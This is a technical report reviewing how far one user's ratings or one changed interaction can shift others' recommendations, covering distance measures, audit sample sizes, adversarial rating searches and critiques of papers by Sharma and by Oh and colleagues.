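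"On the order of" leaves out a constant, but we can work out its approximate size here. The sum of √(p × q) measures how much two distributions overlap. Gibbs and Su give a rule for independent draws that amounts to multiplying these overlaps. One recommendation has an overlap of 0.988, so n recommendations have an overlap of 0.988 to the power n, which is about 0.30 for 100 recommendations. The bounds in the previous section convert overlap into error rates, which puts the number of recommendations the auditor needs between 69 and 191.

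A and B lose probability in the same proportion, so it makes no difference which of them appears. The best test here is therefore to count how often X appears. If X makes up more than about 32% of the recommendations, the auditor concludes that the ratings have changed. By a normal approximation, the auditor needs about 110 recommendations.

Total variation alone doesn't determine how many recommendations are needed to detect a change. For example, one system shows two films equally often, then starts showing one of them 51% of the time. Another has always shown the same film, then starts showing a new one 1% of the time. Both changes move one percentage point of probability, but 1/H² is about 20,000 for the first system and 200 for the second. A single appearance of the new film proves that something has changed, while a slight imbalance between two familiar films takes a very long time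 to establish.

An auditor may also want different limits for the two kinds of error. One monitoring a million users, for example, would need false alarms to be much rarer than missed attacks. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) extend the theory to unequal error rates in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. In their formula, the number of observations needed depends on other members of the Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon families, so 1/H² is no longer a reliable guide.

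#### When the observations are not clean

Some of what a user sees, such as an advertisement or an editor's pick, may come from neither distribution. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that this does little harm if the share of such items is small compared with H², which is about 1% in the example. When the share is larger, a slight increase in it can multiply the required number of observations many times over for some pairs of distributions. If the auditor slightly underestimates the share when setting up the test, the test can be no better than guessing.

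Suresh proposes a test that is more robust to small departures from the expected distributions. It scores each recommendation as (p − q) / (p + q) and uses the sign of the average score. In the example, each appearance of A or B scores 0.11 and each appearance of X scores −0.22, so a negative average indicates the edit. Every score lies between −1 and 1. The standard likelihood-ratio test has no such limit, so one film that is almost impossible under one of the distributions can decide the result.

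These results apply more to an auditor who can query a system repeatedly than to an ordinary user, who doesn't know either distribution. Most systems also stop recommending a film once the user has watched it, so the recommendations aren't independent draws. A user who never suspects an attack may not notice one even after a thousand recommendations, whatever the value of H.

### Ranked lists

Many systems show a fixed list instead of drawing items at random. The edit to X gave a Jaccard score of 1/3 for the fourth user's top two items, but the score depends heavily on the length of the list. It would be 0 if the system showed one item and 1 if it showed all three.

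The Jaccard score and the Hellinger distance are directly related if we imagine a user who picks an item at random from the list. Each of the K items then has a probability of 1/K, and for a Jaccard score of J,

H² = (1 − J) / (1 + J).

A score of 1/3 gives an H² of 1/2 and an H of 0.71. The same edit produced an H of 0.110 under the softmax policy with beta = 1, so the rule that turns scores into recommendations can matter more than the distance formula.

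#### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap, which Oh and colleagues use alongside the Jaccard score, takes order into account. It compares the two lists at every depth and gives more weight to the shallow ones, because people pay more attention to the top of a list:

RBO = (1 − c) × sum over depths d of c^(d−1) × (items shared by the two top-d lists) / d.

We can think of the parameter c, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability that a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next. At 0.9, the value Oh and colleagues recommend, a reader looks at ten items on average.

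In the example, the full ranking changes from A, B, X to X, A, B. The top-one lists share no items, the top-two lists share one of their two items, and the top-three lists share all three. With c = 0.9, RBO is 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1) = 0.126.

This score understates how similar the lists are because the formula stops at the end of the list. Even two identical lists of three items score only 0.271, and two identical lists of ten score 0.65. Dividing by the highest possible score for the list length corrects for this and gives 0.46 for the example. The correction makes no practical difference for a ranking of a thousand items.

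Oh and colleagues say that two randomly shuffled lists have an RBO of about 0.5, but their formula gives a much lower value when c is 0.9. Two random rankings of N items share, on average, a fraction d/N of their top d items. With c at 0.9, the expected RBO is therefore about 10/N, which is 0.002 for the 5,597 places in one of their datasets. It would be about 0.5 if every depth had equal weight. So if they used 0.9, models whose RBO fell to about 0.5 were still far from producing random lists, and their top recommendations must have overlapped considerably.

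#### When lists and distributions disagree

A recommendation list can change completely while the distribution hardly changes. Suppose item A has a score of 3.500 and item X has a score of 3.499, and an edit raises X to 3.501. A system that shows one item replaces A with X, so the Jaccard score between the old and new lists is 0, but the Hellinger distance at beta = 1 is only about 0.0003.

H can also rise when no list changes. If the two people who rated A change their ratings from 3 and 4 to 5, A's score rises to 5 and its probability goes from 42% to 76%. The order is still A, B, X, so every list stays the same. But H is 0.25, more than twice its value for the edit that put X on top.

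Both results are correct. Users of a system that always shows the top two items would see no effect from the change to A, while users of a system that draws items at random from the distribution would see A almost twice as often. An auditor should therefore measure the output that users see. Even when a system shows fixed lists, the auditor can still use the distribution to check whether an item is close to entering one.

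### A hundredfold promotion

Suppose an attack raises one item's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and reduces all the others in proportion. The Hellinger distance is 0.064, and total variation is about 0.01. By either measure, this is a smaller change than the edit to X, which multiplied X's probability by less than 1.6.

For the user, that seems right, since 99% of the recommendations are drawn as before. But if the same thing happens to a million users who each receive ten recommendations a day, the seller's item goes from 1,000 appearances a day to 100,000. A distance computed for a single user cannot capture this gain, because it comes from adding small changes across many users.

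A better measure of promotion is lift, the item's probability after the change divided by its probability before. Here it is 100. Sharma and colleagues use lift to report how far users can raise an item's probability through their own ratings. Lift has the opposite weakness, because it is also 100 for an item that goes from one chance in a billion to one in ten million, which almost nobody will see. It makes sense to report both probabilities along with the lift. Studies of fake profiles usually measure promotion by the hit ratio, the share of users whose list contains the target item, or by the prediction shift, the change in its predicted score.

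### Similar films and harmful ones

None of the distances so far account for how similar items are to one another. Suppose a recommender shows a child a cartoon half the time, its sequel a quarter of the time and a horror film a quarter of the time. One attack moves 20 percentage points from the cartoon to the sequel, and another moves them from the cartoon to the horror film. A parent would consider the second attack worse, but H is 0.165 and total variation is 0.2 in both cases.

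The Wasserstein distance, also called the transport distance, takes the items' similarity into account. It measures how far probability must move between items to turn the old distribution into the new one. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two items, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. If the cartoon is 0.1 from its sequel and 1 from the horror film, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the attack involving the sequel and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the one involving the horror film. If every pair of different items were at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance would equal total variation.

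The main difficulty is deciding how far apart the items are. The recommender's own item vectors are a convenient source, but the attacker's ratings change those vectors too, so an attack might shorten the distances used to measure it. An auditor can avoid this by using distances computed before the attack or by basing them on the items' content. Even without an attack, ratings are a doubtful guide to harm. If the same teenagers watch fitness videos and videos that promote starvation, a recommender may learn that the two are similar.

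The Wasserstein distance also takes more computation. The Hellinger distance needs one pass through the catalogue, but the Wasserstein distance requires solving an optimisation problem over pairs of items, and the 3,706 films in MovieLens-1M form almost 14 million pairs. Restricting the calculation to the few hundred most likely items makes it manageable but ignores changes among the rest.

Like the other distances, the Wasserstein distance doesn't indicate whether a change was for the worse. If the concern is a known category of harmful material, comparing its total probability before and after the attack is simpler and more informative. The Wasserstein distance can also understate harm to sellers. If two shops sell the same toaster, an attack that moves every recommendation from one shop to the other would produce a distance close to zero, although it could ruin the shop that lost them.

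The choice of measure therefore depends on whose interests are at stake. Total variation is the easiest way to explain the overall stability of one user's recommendations, while the Hellinger distance is better for judging whether an auditor could detect the change. A shopkeeper who suspects a rival of buying ratings needs the probabilities and lift of particular products. The Wasserstein distance is worth the extra effort when the worry is that an attack has changed the kind of material a person sees.

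### Noise from retraining

Recommendations can also change even when the ratings stay the same. Training a neural recommender usually starts from random numbers and processes the ratings in a random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. A measured distance is evidence of manipulation only if it is larger than the distances between such runs.

Oh and colleagues avoid this noise by fixing the random seed. This is the right way to show that an edit had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect was unusual. A small change early in training alters every later step, and the resulting model may differ from the original no more than one trained with another seed would. An operator who retrains every night with a new seed needs to know whether an edit changes the model more than a new seed does.

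Suppose retraining can put X's score for the fourth user anywhere between 2.8 and 3.2. At beta = 1, two runs on unchanged data can then differ by as much as H = 0.062. The edit from 3 to 5 gives H = 0.110, which is more than retraining alone would produce. An edit from 3 to 4 gives H = 0.053, which could not be distinguished from ordinary retraining with a single pair of runs.

An operator can set a baseline by training the model perhaps twenty times on the same unaltered data and recording the distances between the runs for each user. The operator then trains it several times on the altered data and checks whether the distances between altered and unaltered runs are larger. Each user needs a separate baseline because Oh and colleagues found that lists changed more for people whose recommendations were already inaccurate.

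Noise does not average out to zero in these comparisons because a distance cannot be negative. Searching for the most damaging edit makes the problem worse. If an auditor tries 100 harmless edits and counts any distance above the 95th percentile of the noise as damage, about five will look damaging by chance, and the auditor will select the one with the largest distance. The auditor should retest the selected edit with random seeds that were not used in the search.

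An outsider who can only count recommendations must also allow for sampling error. For two samples of n recommendations from the same distribution over m equally likely items, H² is roughly (m − 1) / 4n when n is large. With 3,706 films and 100,000 recommendations in each sample, the measured H would be about 0.1 even if nothing had changed, almost as large as the effect of the edit to X. Grouping the films into a few dozen genres would reduce this error considerably, but would hide an attack that replaced one film with another of the same genre.

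## Choosing the ratings that move a target user most

Instability is the largest effect another user can have, so measuring it requires finding the ratings that produce that effect. An attacker has to solve the same problem. Sharma and colleagues call user 2, who chooses the ratings, the adversary. They describe one search for edits to past ratings and another for future ratings, and they ran both on real data.

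### How far one rating moves a score

The searches rely on a shortcut that the first section described. Every user's vector stays fixed, and the system solves again only for the vectors of the items that the adversary rates. Let P be a table with one row for each person who rated an item, containing that person's vector, and let r be the list of their ratings. The least-squares solution is

item vector = (PᵀP)⁻¹ Pᵀ r.

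If an adversary with the vector v changes their rating by an amount Δ, the item's score for a target user with the vector u changes by

Δ × uᵀ(PᵀP)⁻¹v.

The multiplier after Δ is the adversary's leverage over the target user for that item. It depends on who rated the item, but not on the ratings they gave. In the small example, the leverage is 1/3, so raising a rating from 3 to 5 adds 0.67 to X's score. The leverage can be negative, in which case a higher rating lowers the score.

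Sharma and colleagues credit the shortcut to *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020), but they apply it differently. Yao and colleagues simulate one person using a recommender and recompute only that person's vector after each interaction. They keep the item vectors fixed until the next full retraining, because commercial services very rarely update a whole model after every click. One person's ratings therefore cannot affect anybody else between retrainings. Sharma and colleagues update the item vectors instead, which models part of what a retraining would do.

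### The search through past ratings

The algorithm for past-k instability works as follows:

1. Train the model without the adversary's last k ratings, and record the target user's recommendation distribution.
2. Start with the ratings that the adversary actually gave to those k items.
3. Move any rating below 1 up to 1 and any rating above 5 down to 5.
4. Solve again for the vector of each of the k items, using the current choice of ratings.
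5. Compute the target user's new distribution and its Hellinger distance, H, from the recorded one.
6. Calculate how H would respond to a small change in each rating, adjust the ratings in the direction that increases H, and return to step 3.

The definition compares an edited history with the real one, but the distribution in step 1 comes from a model fitted without the last k ratings. Suppose two people gave X a 3 and the adversary honestly gave it a 5. Without the adversary, X has a score of 3.0. Restoring the honest 5 raises the score to 3.67, and at beta = 1 the algorithm records an H of 0.11 although nobody has edited a rating.

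An auditor can avoid this by first solving for the item vectors with the real ratings and measuring every distance from those vectors. The search then has to start away from the real ratings, because H is 0 there and its slope doesn't show which way to go.

The starting point also matters because a search can stop before it finds the best rating. In the small example with beta = 5, H is 0 when the adversary's rating of X is 3, and it grows as the rating moves away in either direction. A search that starts at 2 goes down to 1 and stops with an H of 0.14, while one that starts at 4 goes up to 5, where H is 0.47. Reachability doesn't have this problem. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) shows that the logarithm of an item's probability is a concave function of the user's own ratings in models of this kind,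 so any search that keeps climbing reaches the highest point.

### The search through future ratings

Dean, Rich and Recht's earlier paper on reachability, *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019), distinguished "history edits" to existing ratings from "reactions" to a batch of newly recommended items. Future-k instability extends reactions over several steps.

For k = 5, the algorithm starts with a random table of 18,530 ratings, one for each film at each step. It then simulates five rounds. In each round, the adversary receives the top-scored film they have not yet rated and gives it the table's rating for that film at that step. The algorithm then computes H for the target user and adjusts the table as it does in the search through past ratings. Sharma and colleagues always show the adversary the top film because drawing films at random would produce many more sequences and make the results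 noisier.

For matrix factorisation, nearly all of this table is unnecessary. When the adversary rates a film, only that film's vector changes, not the adversary's own, so the next film is the same whatever rating they gave. The sequence is therefore the adversary's current top five, and only five of the 18,530 numbers have any effect.

Rating a war film 1 would probably change which films the system showed next. The simplification removes this effect, although the future-looking definition was designed to include it. A recurrent neural network can retain the effect if the system recalculates the adversary's vector from their latest ratings.

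### Searching without gradients

An auditor who sees only the system's outputs can still estimate the slope. Sharma and colleagues draw a random direction z in the space of ratings, then move all the ratings from their original values by a small step ε along z and, separately, by the same step in the opposite direction. The difference between the two results, divided by 2ε, estimates the slope along z.

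For a single rating of X at beta = 1, H is 0.059 when the rating is 4.1 and 0.048 when it is 3.9. The estimated slope is (0.059 − 0.048) / 0.2, or about 0.055 per star, so the search raises the rating. Each estimate takes two queries, however many ratings the adversary controls. The printed formula takes the absolute value of the difference and leaves out z, so it couldn't show whether to raise or lower a rating. The usual estimator keeps the sign and multiplies by z, and Sharma and colleagues' code presumably did the same, since their search worked.

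### Are the most damaging ratings always extreme?

Sharma and colleagues claim in Proposition 5.2 that, for past-k instability under matrix factorisation, the distance is a quasi-convex function of the adversary's ratings. This means that along a straight line between two choices of ratings, the distance never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. They also claim that the largest distance occurs on the boundary of the allowed ratings. If it always occurs where every rating is as high or as low as possible, the search becomes much simpler.

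Their proof uses the squared L2 distance instead of the Hellinger distance, and two of its steps are wrong.

The first mistake is to treat an item's softmax probability as a convex function of its score. At the midpoint between two scores, a convex function can't exceed the average of its values at those scores. With two items and a beta of 1, as one item's lead over the other grows from 0 to 2 to 4, its probability rises from 50% to 88% to 98%. The midpoint value of 88% exceeds 74%, the average of the first and last values.

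The second mistake is to assume that a sum of quasi-convex functions is quasi-convex. For x between 0 and 4, the functions min(x, 1) and min(4 − x, 1) are both quasi-convex. Their sum is 1 at x = 0, 2 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 4, so it is not quasi-convex, because a quasi-convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint.

#### A proof for the Hellinger distance

The conclusion about extreme ratings is still correct, and it also holds for the Hellinger distance. The following derivation is this report's own.

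Suppose the adversary changes the rating of one item, X, while the scores of all the others stay where they are. Let s be X's new score and x = exp(beta × s / 2). The softmax policy now recommends X with probability x² / (x² + S), where S is the sum of exp(beta × score) over the other items. Putting the new probabilities into the formula for the Hellinger distance gives

sum of √(p × q) = (ax + B) / √(x² + S).

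Here a is the square root of X's original probability. B is the sum, over the other items, of √(original probability) × exp(beta × current score / 2). The new rating of X does not affect a, B or S.

The slope of this expression has the same sign as aS − Bx, so the sum rises until x reaches aS/B and then falls. Since H² is 1 minus the sum, H falls and then rises. Over any range of ratings, H is therefore largest at one of the two ends.

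The argument holds whatever the other ratings are, so we can apply it to several ratings in turn. Starting from any choice of k ratings, we can move the first to whichever end of its range gives the larger H, then do the same with the second, and so on. H never decreases, and at the end every rating is a 1 or a 5. So no choice of ratings gives a larger H than the best combination of 1s and 5s. For k = 5 there are 2⁵ = 32 such combinations, and an auditor can try them all.

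As an example with two ratings, suppose the adversary gave X a 3 and A a 4, and that A's only other rating is a 3. At beta = 1, the four corners have these effects on the fourth user:

| Rating of A | Rating of X | Score of A | Score of X | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.33 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.67 | 0.09 |

The most damaging combination lowers the favourite and raises the last-ranked item. Once the adversary has given A a 1, the least damaging rating of X is about 1.7 instead of the original 3, but the most damaging rating is still at an end of the scale.

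The same result holds for other distances. When only X's score changes, the other items' shares stay in the same proportions to one another, so the distribution moves along a straight line between "always X" and "never X". The squared Hellinger distance, total variation, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and squared L2 are all convex functions of the new distribution, so along a straight line each is largest at an end. This also repairs the second claim of the proposition for the distance that Sharma and colleagues used.

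The first claim, that the distance is quasi-convex, is false when there is more than one rating. Suppose a system has three films and beta is 5. The adversary is the only person who rated X and Y, gave both a 5, and has the same vector as the target user. The third film has a score of 4. Changing only X or only Y to 1 gives an H of 0.54. Halfway between these two choices, X and Y both have a 3, so the third film has the highest score, and H is 0.91. The maximum is still at a corner, where X and Y both have a 1 and H is 0.97.

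#### What the proof assumes

The proof requires each rating to affect only one item's score and to move it in a consistent direction. Recomputing the item vectors with the user vectors fixed satisfies both conditions, with or without a penalty on long vectors. A system that cuts off predicted scores at 1 and 5 also satisfies them. The proof also assumes a softmax policy over a fixed set of items. If an adversary only gives ratings between 2 and 4 to look ordinary, the same argument applies to that range.

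A full retraining violates the first condition because one rating can shift the vectors of other users and items. A neural network may violate the second. For instance, it might learn to give 1s and 5s little weight because the people who give them are poor predictors of other users' tastes. A 4 could then do more damage than a 5. For such systems, the corners are a good place to start a search, but the most damaging ratings might be elsewhere.

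The result extends to several adversaries as long as the list of items that each one rates stays fixed. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu et al., 2022) had earlier defined stability for groups of this kind, where the attacker may change, add or delete the data of up to a set number of other users. The paper gave no method for computing it. Trying every corner would not be practical, because fifty accounts with five ratings each have 2²⁵⁰ corners. An attacker with that many accounts would have to use gradients or improve one rating at a time, and neither method is certain to find the maximum.

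#### Up or down?

Knowing that the best rating is a 1 or a 5 doesn't determine which. Lowering an item can at most remove it from the recommendations. If its original probability was p, removing it completely gives

H² = 1 − √(1 − p).

If an item that the system shows 1% of the time disappears, H is therefore at most 0.07. Raising the same item's probability can produce a much larger H, because the item could end up with almost all the probability. In a large catalogue, where most items have tiny probabilities, the adversary will usually do best by giving 5s to obscure items and 1s only to the target user's current favourites. When the leverage is negative, the adversary swaps the 1s and 5s.

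### What the experiments found

Sharma and colleagues tested the searches on MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users. They compared matrix factorisation, using vectors of 100 numbers, with a recurrent recommender network. The recurrent network computes user and item vectors from their rating histories, using two neural networks that read the ratings one at a time. To measure instability, they drew 20% of the users at random and split them equally into target users and adversaries, giving about 365,000 target-adversary pairs.

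Under matrix factorisation, most pairs had an instability close to 0 or 1, meaning the adversary could either hardly affect the target user or replace nearly everything the target user was likely to see. The recurrent network was more stable on average, and its instability values did not cluster near 1.

Instability grew as k went from 1 to 5. This is expected for past ratings, since an adversary who may edit five ratings can still choose to edit only one. If five edits each have a similar small effect on a different, rarely shown film, their squared distances roughly add up, so H is about √5, or 2.2, times as large as for one edit.

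The black-box search reached the same solution as the search with gradients. As a benchmark for both, Sharma and colleagues also computed the value from trying every combination of extreme ratings. For k = 5, there is little reason to use any other method, because trying every combination takes only 32 queries, needs no gradients and can't stop at the wrong end of the scale. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added rating and exceeds a million at 20 ratings.

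The comparison of very active with moderately active adversaries used matrix factorisation, and the moderately active group came from the people ranked between 200th and 300th by number of ratings. The two averages were 0.296 (confidence interval 0.240 to 0.353) and 0.194 (0.155 to 0.233), so the intervals are narrowly separated.

The fixed sequence of films in the future-k search may explain the difference. A very active user has already rated most of the well-known films, so the system has to recommend less familiar ones, where a single rating has more effect. This could also explain why the difference was smaller for past ratings, where both groups were editing their ratings of films they had already chosen to watch. If so, the result reflects which films these users have left to rate more than any general power to influence others.

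The comparison between the two systems is hard to interpret because the researchers updated them differently. They solved for new item vectors in matrix factorisation after each change, but fed the altered history to the recurrent network without changing its weights, as retraining would have done. Sharma and colleagues suggest that small changes to a dataset have little influence on large neural networks, but the experiment did not include retraining the network on a changed dataset.

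### Does more randomness make recommendations more stable?

The paper contradicts itself about beta. In the results section, average instability falls as beta rises from 0.2 to 6, so less random recommendations are more stable. The conclusion is consistent with this result, but the introduction's list of contributions says that more randomness helps stability.

Instability cannot fall over the whole range of beta, because it starts at zero. When beta is 0, every item is equally likely whatever its score, so no rating can change anything. As beta rises from there, instability can only grow at first. For small values of beta, H for a single changed score is approximately

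beta × size of the change × √(p(1 − p) / 8),

where p is the item's probability.

What happens at higher values depends on whether the adversary can change the item at the top. The table shows H for two edits to X, which starts with a rating of 3:

| Beta | Edit to 5 | Edit to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Changing the rating to 5 puts X above A. At a beta of 50 the system almost always shows the top item, so the fourth user's recommendations change from nearly all A to nearly all X. Changing the rating to 1 leaves A on top. The effect of this edit peaks at about 0.16 when beta is near 3, then fades as beta rises further because the system almost never recommends X even without the edit.

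Curmei and colleagues prove a similar result for reachability. As beta grows, the highest probability that a user can give an item approaches 1 if their ratings can put it at the top, and 0 if they can't. By the same reasoning, and leaving ties aside, instability approaches 1 for every pair in which the adversary can change the target user's top item, and 0 for every other pair. The average over all pairs therefore starts at 0 and ends at the share of pairs in which the adversary can do this. If it climbs steadily, more randomness helps stability, as the introduction says. But it may instead rise above that share and then fall back to it.

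Sharma and colleagues explain their result with the extreme case, where all the probability is on one item and the recommendations are perfectly stable. But they are stable only while the same item stays on top. An operator who raises beta to protect users would make most of them safer but leave a minority completely exposed, which an average would hide.

The paper is also inconsistent about reachability, saying in one place that randomness harms it and in another that randomness increases it. The effect depends on whether reachability is measured by probability or by lift, the ratio of the new probability to the old one. In Curmei and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, users could push many more films above the probability each would have under purely random selection when beta was low. When beta was higher, more films could reach a probability above 5%, and the lift was larger throughout.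 Curmei and colleagues warn that at very high beta the lift is large mainly because the original probability was small. Sharma and colleagues likewise found lifts of around 1,000 at a beta of 5, but mostly slightly above 1 at 0.8.

### Signs of scores outside the rating scale

The reported fall in instability from a beta of 0.2 is hard to reconcile with the cluster of values near 1. If every predicted score lies between 1 and 5, editing five ratings in a catalogue of 3,706 films can produce an H of at most about 0.013 at a beta of 0.2, and about 0.10 at 0.8, because five films have only a tiny share of the recommendations. If the average started below 0.013 and fell from there, hardly any pairs could be near 1. Some predicted scores were therefore probably far outside the rating scale, unless the code differed from the published formulas in some other way.

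The step that solves for the item vectors could have produced such scores, because Sharma and colleagues leave out the usual penalty on long vectors there. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and a film has two raters, with the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), who both gave it a 3. The film's vector is then (3, 0), and a target user with the vector (1, 1) has a predicted score of 3. If the second rater changes their rating to 5, the only film vector that fits both ratings is (3, 20), and the target user's predicted score rises to 23. The two raters have almost the same tastes, so fitting their different ratings requires a very large weight on the small difference between them.

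A penalty prevents this. Curmei and colleagues include one when they recalculate user vectors, replacing (PᵀP)⁻¹ with (PᵀP + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the edit still raises the target user's score for the film substantially, from 2.99 to 4.89, but the score stays on the scale.

The problem is worse for films with few ratings. At least 100 raters are needed to determine a vector of 100 numbers. With fewer, infinitely many vectors fit the ratings perfectly, and the inverse in Sharma and colleagues' formula doesn't exist. Software can still return one of these vectors, but which one depends on its method. With only slightly more than 100 raters, the inverse exists but can be very sensitive to small changes. The average film in MovieLens-1M has 270 ratings, but Curmei and colleagues report that popularity follows a power law, with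 a few films collecting a large share of the ratings and many getting very few. A substantial part of the catalogue may therefore be affected.

Scores outside the scale could also explain the unexpected effect of beta. If the gaps between scores are ten times too large, the system behaves as if beta were ten times higher, so the range from 0.2 to 6 acts like 2 to 60. In the small example, the effect of the edit to 1 peaks and dies away over about that range. The high instability of very active adversaries might have the same cause, since the films they haven't rated probably have few raters. The gap between the two systems might too, because the recurrent network never solves these equations.

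This is an inference from the published formulas and results, and only rerunning the experiments with the penalty included, and with separate results for films with many and few raters, could confirm it. The new run could also recalculate every item vector without changing any ratings, which should give H = 0 for every pair. Until someone does this, the figures for matrix factorisation are weak evidence about how much one person can affect another on a real service. The definitions and the result about extreme ratings don't depend on those figures.

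### Later work

No replication of the paper by Sharma and colleagues seems to have appeared by October 2026. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the paper as a preprint. Li and colleagues cite it in *FunnelAudit* as related work but do not repeat its measurements.

*Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) examines how a model's accuracy changes when its operator retrains it on data that have shifted, with no adversary involved. In preliminary results on data from the book-rating site Goodreads, a method based on similar users was more stable than two models that use vectors, but it adapted less well to new data. That ranking can't be applied to attacks, because a model's accuracy can hold steady through retraining even if a single rating can change what a particular person sees.

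## How much one changed interaction can do

The searches described so far recompute only a few item vectors and keep the rest of the model fixed. Oh and colleagues instead changed one interaction, without targeting any user or item, and retrained the whole model. They measured Rank List Sensitivity, the average similarity between each user's recommendation lists from the original and retrained models. They concluded that one random change "drastically changes the recommendation lists of all users".

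### The retraining experiment

The experiment used sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of their earlier ones. The data are timestamped records of user actions and contain no ratings.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | What an interaction records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 980 | 1,000 | 1,293,103 | Playing a song |
| Foursquare | 2,106 | 5,597 | 192,602 | Checking in at a place |
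| Wikipedia | 1,914 | 1,000 | 142,143 | Editing a page |
| Reddit | 4,675 | 953 | 134,489 | Posting in a forum |

Oh and colleagues trained four models on the first 90% of each user's interactions and tested them on the rest. LSTM and LatentCross are recurrent networks, which read a user's items one at a time. YouTube has used LatentCross. JODIE uses recurrent networks to update a vector for each user and item. TiSASRec uses attention, which weighs all the earlier items at once. The paper describes the change as one interaction in over a million, which is true only of the LastFM dataset. On Foursquare, the source of the most detailed results, it is one in about 173,000 training interactions.

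The table gives the rank-biased overlap (RBO) between the old and new lists on Foursquare. CASPER is the researchers' method for choosing a damaging interaction.

| Change to one interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a random one | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| Delete CASPER's choice | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |
| Replace the item in a random one | 0.780 | 0.914 | 0.941 | 0.949 |
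| Put the least popular item in CASPER's choice | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.523 | 0.519 |

How bad these scores are depends on how much weight RBO gave to the top of the list. As noted earlier, Oh and colleagues' reference score for two shuffled lists suggests a parameter close to 1 rather than the 0.9 they recommend. Results in *FINEST*, a later paper by the same group (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), also point to a value close to 1. In one test, an LSTM had an average RBO of 0.646 but an average Jaccard score of only 0.114 for the top ten items. With a parameter of 0.9, such a low Jaccard score allows an average RBO of at most about 0.66. Reaching even that would require a pattern that real lists would hardly ever show, in which nearly every pair agrees on the first two items, shares none of the next eight, and agrees again just below.

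RBO therefore probably gave almost equal weight to every position in the ranking. If so, a score of 0.52 means that the ranking across all 5,597 positions was close to a random shuffle, but most of those positions are too far down for anyone to see. Everyone's list changed, which is unsurprising because almost any difference between two models will swap a few items in a ranking that long.

The Jaccard score for the top ten is closer to what a user would notice. The 2022 paper shows these scores only in charts, but the later paper gives figures for a larger change, the random deletion of 0.1% of training interactions, or about 170 on Foursquare. The average scores there were 0.168 for LSTM, 0.273 for TiSASRec and 0.354 for BERT4Rec, another attention model. If all users were affected equally, their old and new top-ten lists would share about three, four and five items respectively. "Drastically"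 fairly describes that change, although it took more than one deleted interaction.

### How CASPER chooses an interaction

Finding the most damaging deletion by trial would require retraining the model once for every interaction. CASPER estimates the damage from the training data alone:

1. Make every training interaction a point in a graph.
2. Draw an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next interaction, and another to the next interaction with the same item.
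3. Count the interactions that can be reached by following the arrows, including the starting one. This is the cascading score.
4. Change the interaction with the highest score.

Only interactions with no incoming arrows need a score in step 3, because an interaction always scores higher than the ones its arrows lead to.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal play three songs, P, Q and R, in this order:

| Interaction | Same user's next | Same song's next | Reachable interactions | Score |
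|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana plays P | 3 | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 2. Ben plays Q | 6 | None | 2, 6 | 2 |
| 3. Ana plays R | None | 5 | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 4. Cal plays P | 5 | None | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 5. Cal plays R | None | 6 | 5, 6 | 2 |
| 6. Ben plays R | None | None | 6 | 1 |

CASPER picks interaction 1. Ben has never played P, but Ana's play of P can still affect him. Her play of P changes what the model learns from her play of R, which changes what it learns from Cal's play of R, and then from Ben's.

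The idea came from comparing early and late interactions. When Oh and colleagues deleted a random user's last interaction, LatentCross had an RBO of 0.961. Deleting a random user's first interaction lowered it to 0.856. Some models train on data in time order, so an early change alters the parameters at the start, and every later update builds on those altered parameters.

The score counts arrows but doesn't weight them by the strength of each influence. In a large dataset, most early interactions can probably reach nearly all the later ones, so CASPER may do little more than pick an interaction very near the beginning. This could explain why it did more damage than deleting a random user's first interaction, since that user may have joined late.

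CASPER had the largest effect in every comparison on Foursquare except deletion with JODIE, where an adapted fake-user attack lowered the RBO to 0.719. CASPER's results are therefore a lower bound on the damage one change can do.

### The interaction or the training?

Oh and colleagues fixed the random seed, the initial parameters and the order of the training data, so the changed interaction caused the difference between the lists. But it might have done so only by setting off a chain of tiny numerical differences, as almost any other change would have.

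Neural networks are known to be sensitive to small changes during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares networks that were identical except that one had a single weight multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 rounds of training, they disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different random seeds. The change had much less effect in shorter training runs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports a similar result for image classification and language modelling. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found that tiny disturbances reliably make training runs diverge in an early "chaotic" phase, and that the effect fades quickly afterwards. That would help explain why early interactions matter most to a model that processes its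 data in time order.

None of these experiments used recommenders, but Oh and colleagues' results for LSTM look similar. They tried seven ways of choosing which interaction to delete, and the RBO stayed between 0.771 and 0.788. If the content of the interaction mattered, a random choice should have done less damage than a careful one.

For LatentCross, scores ranged from 0.666 to 0.963 depending on which interaction was deleted. Deleting the interaction that had contributed most to reducing the model's errors gave the highest score, so it disturbed the lists less than deleting a random one. An interaction's position seems to matter more than what the model learns from it.

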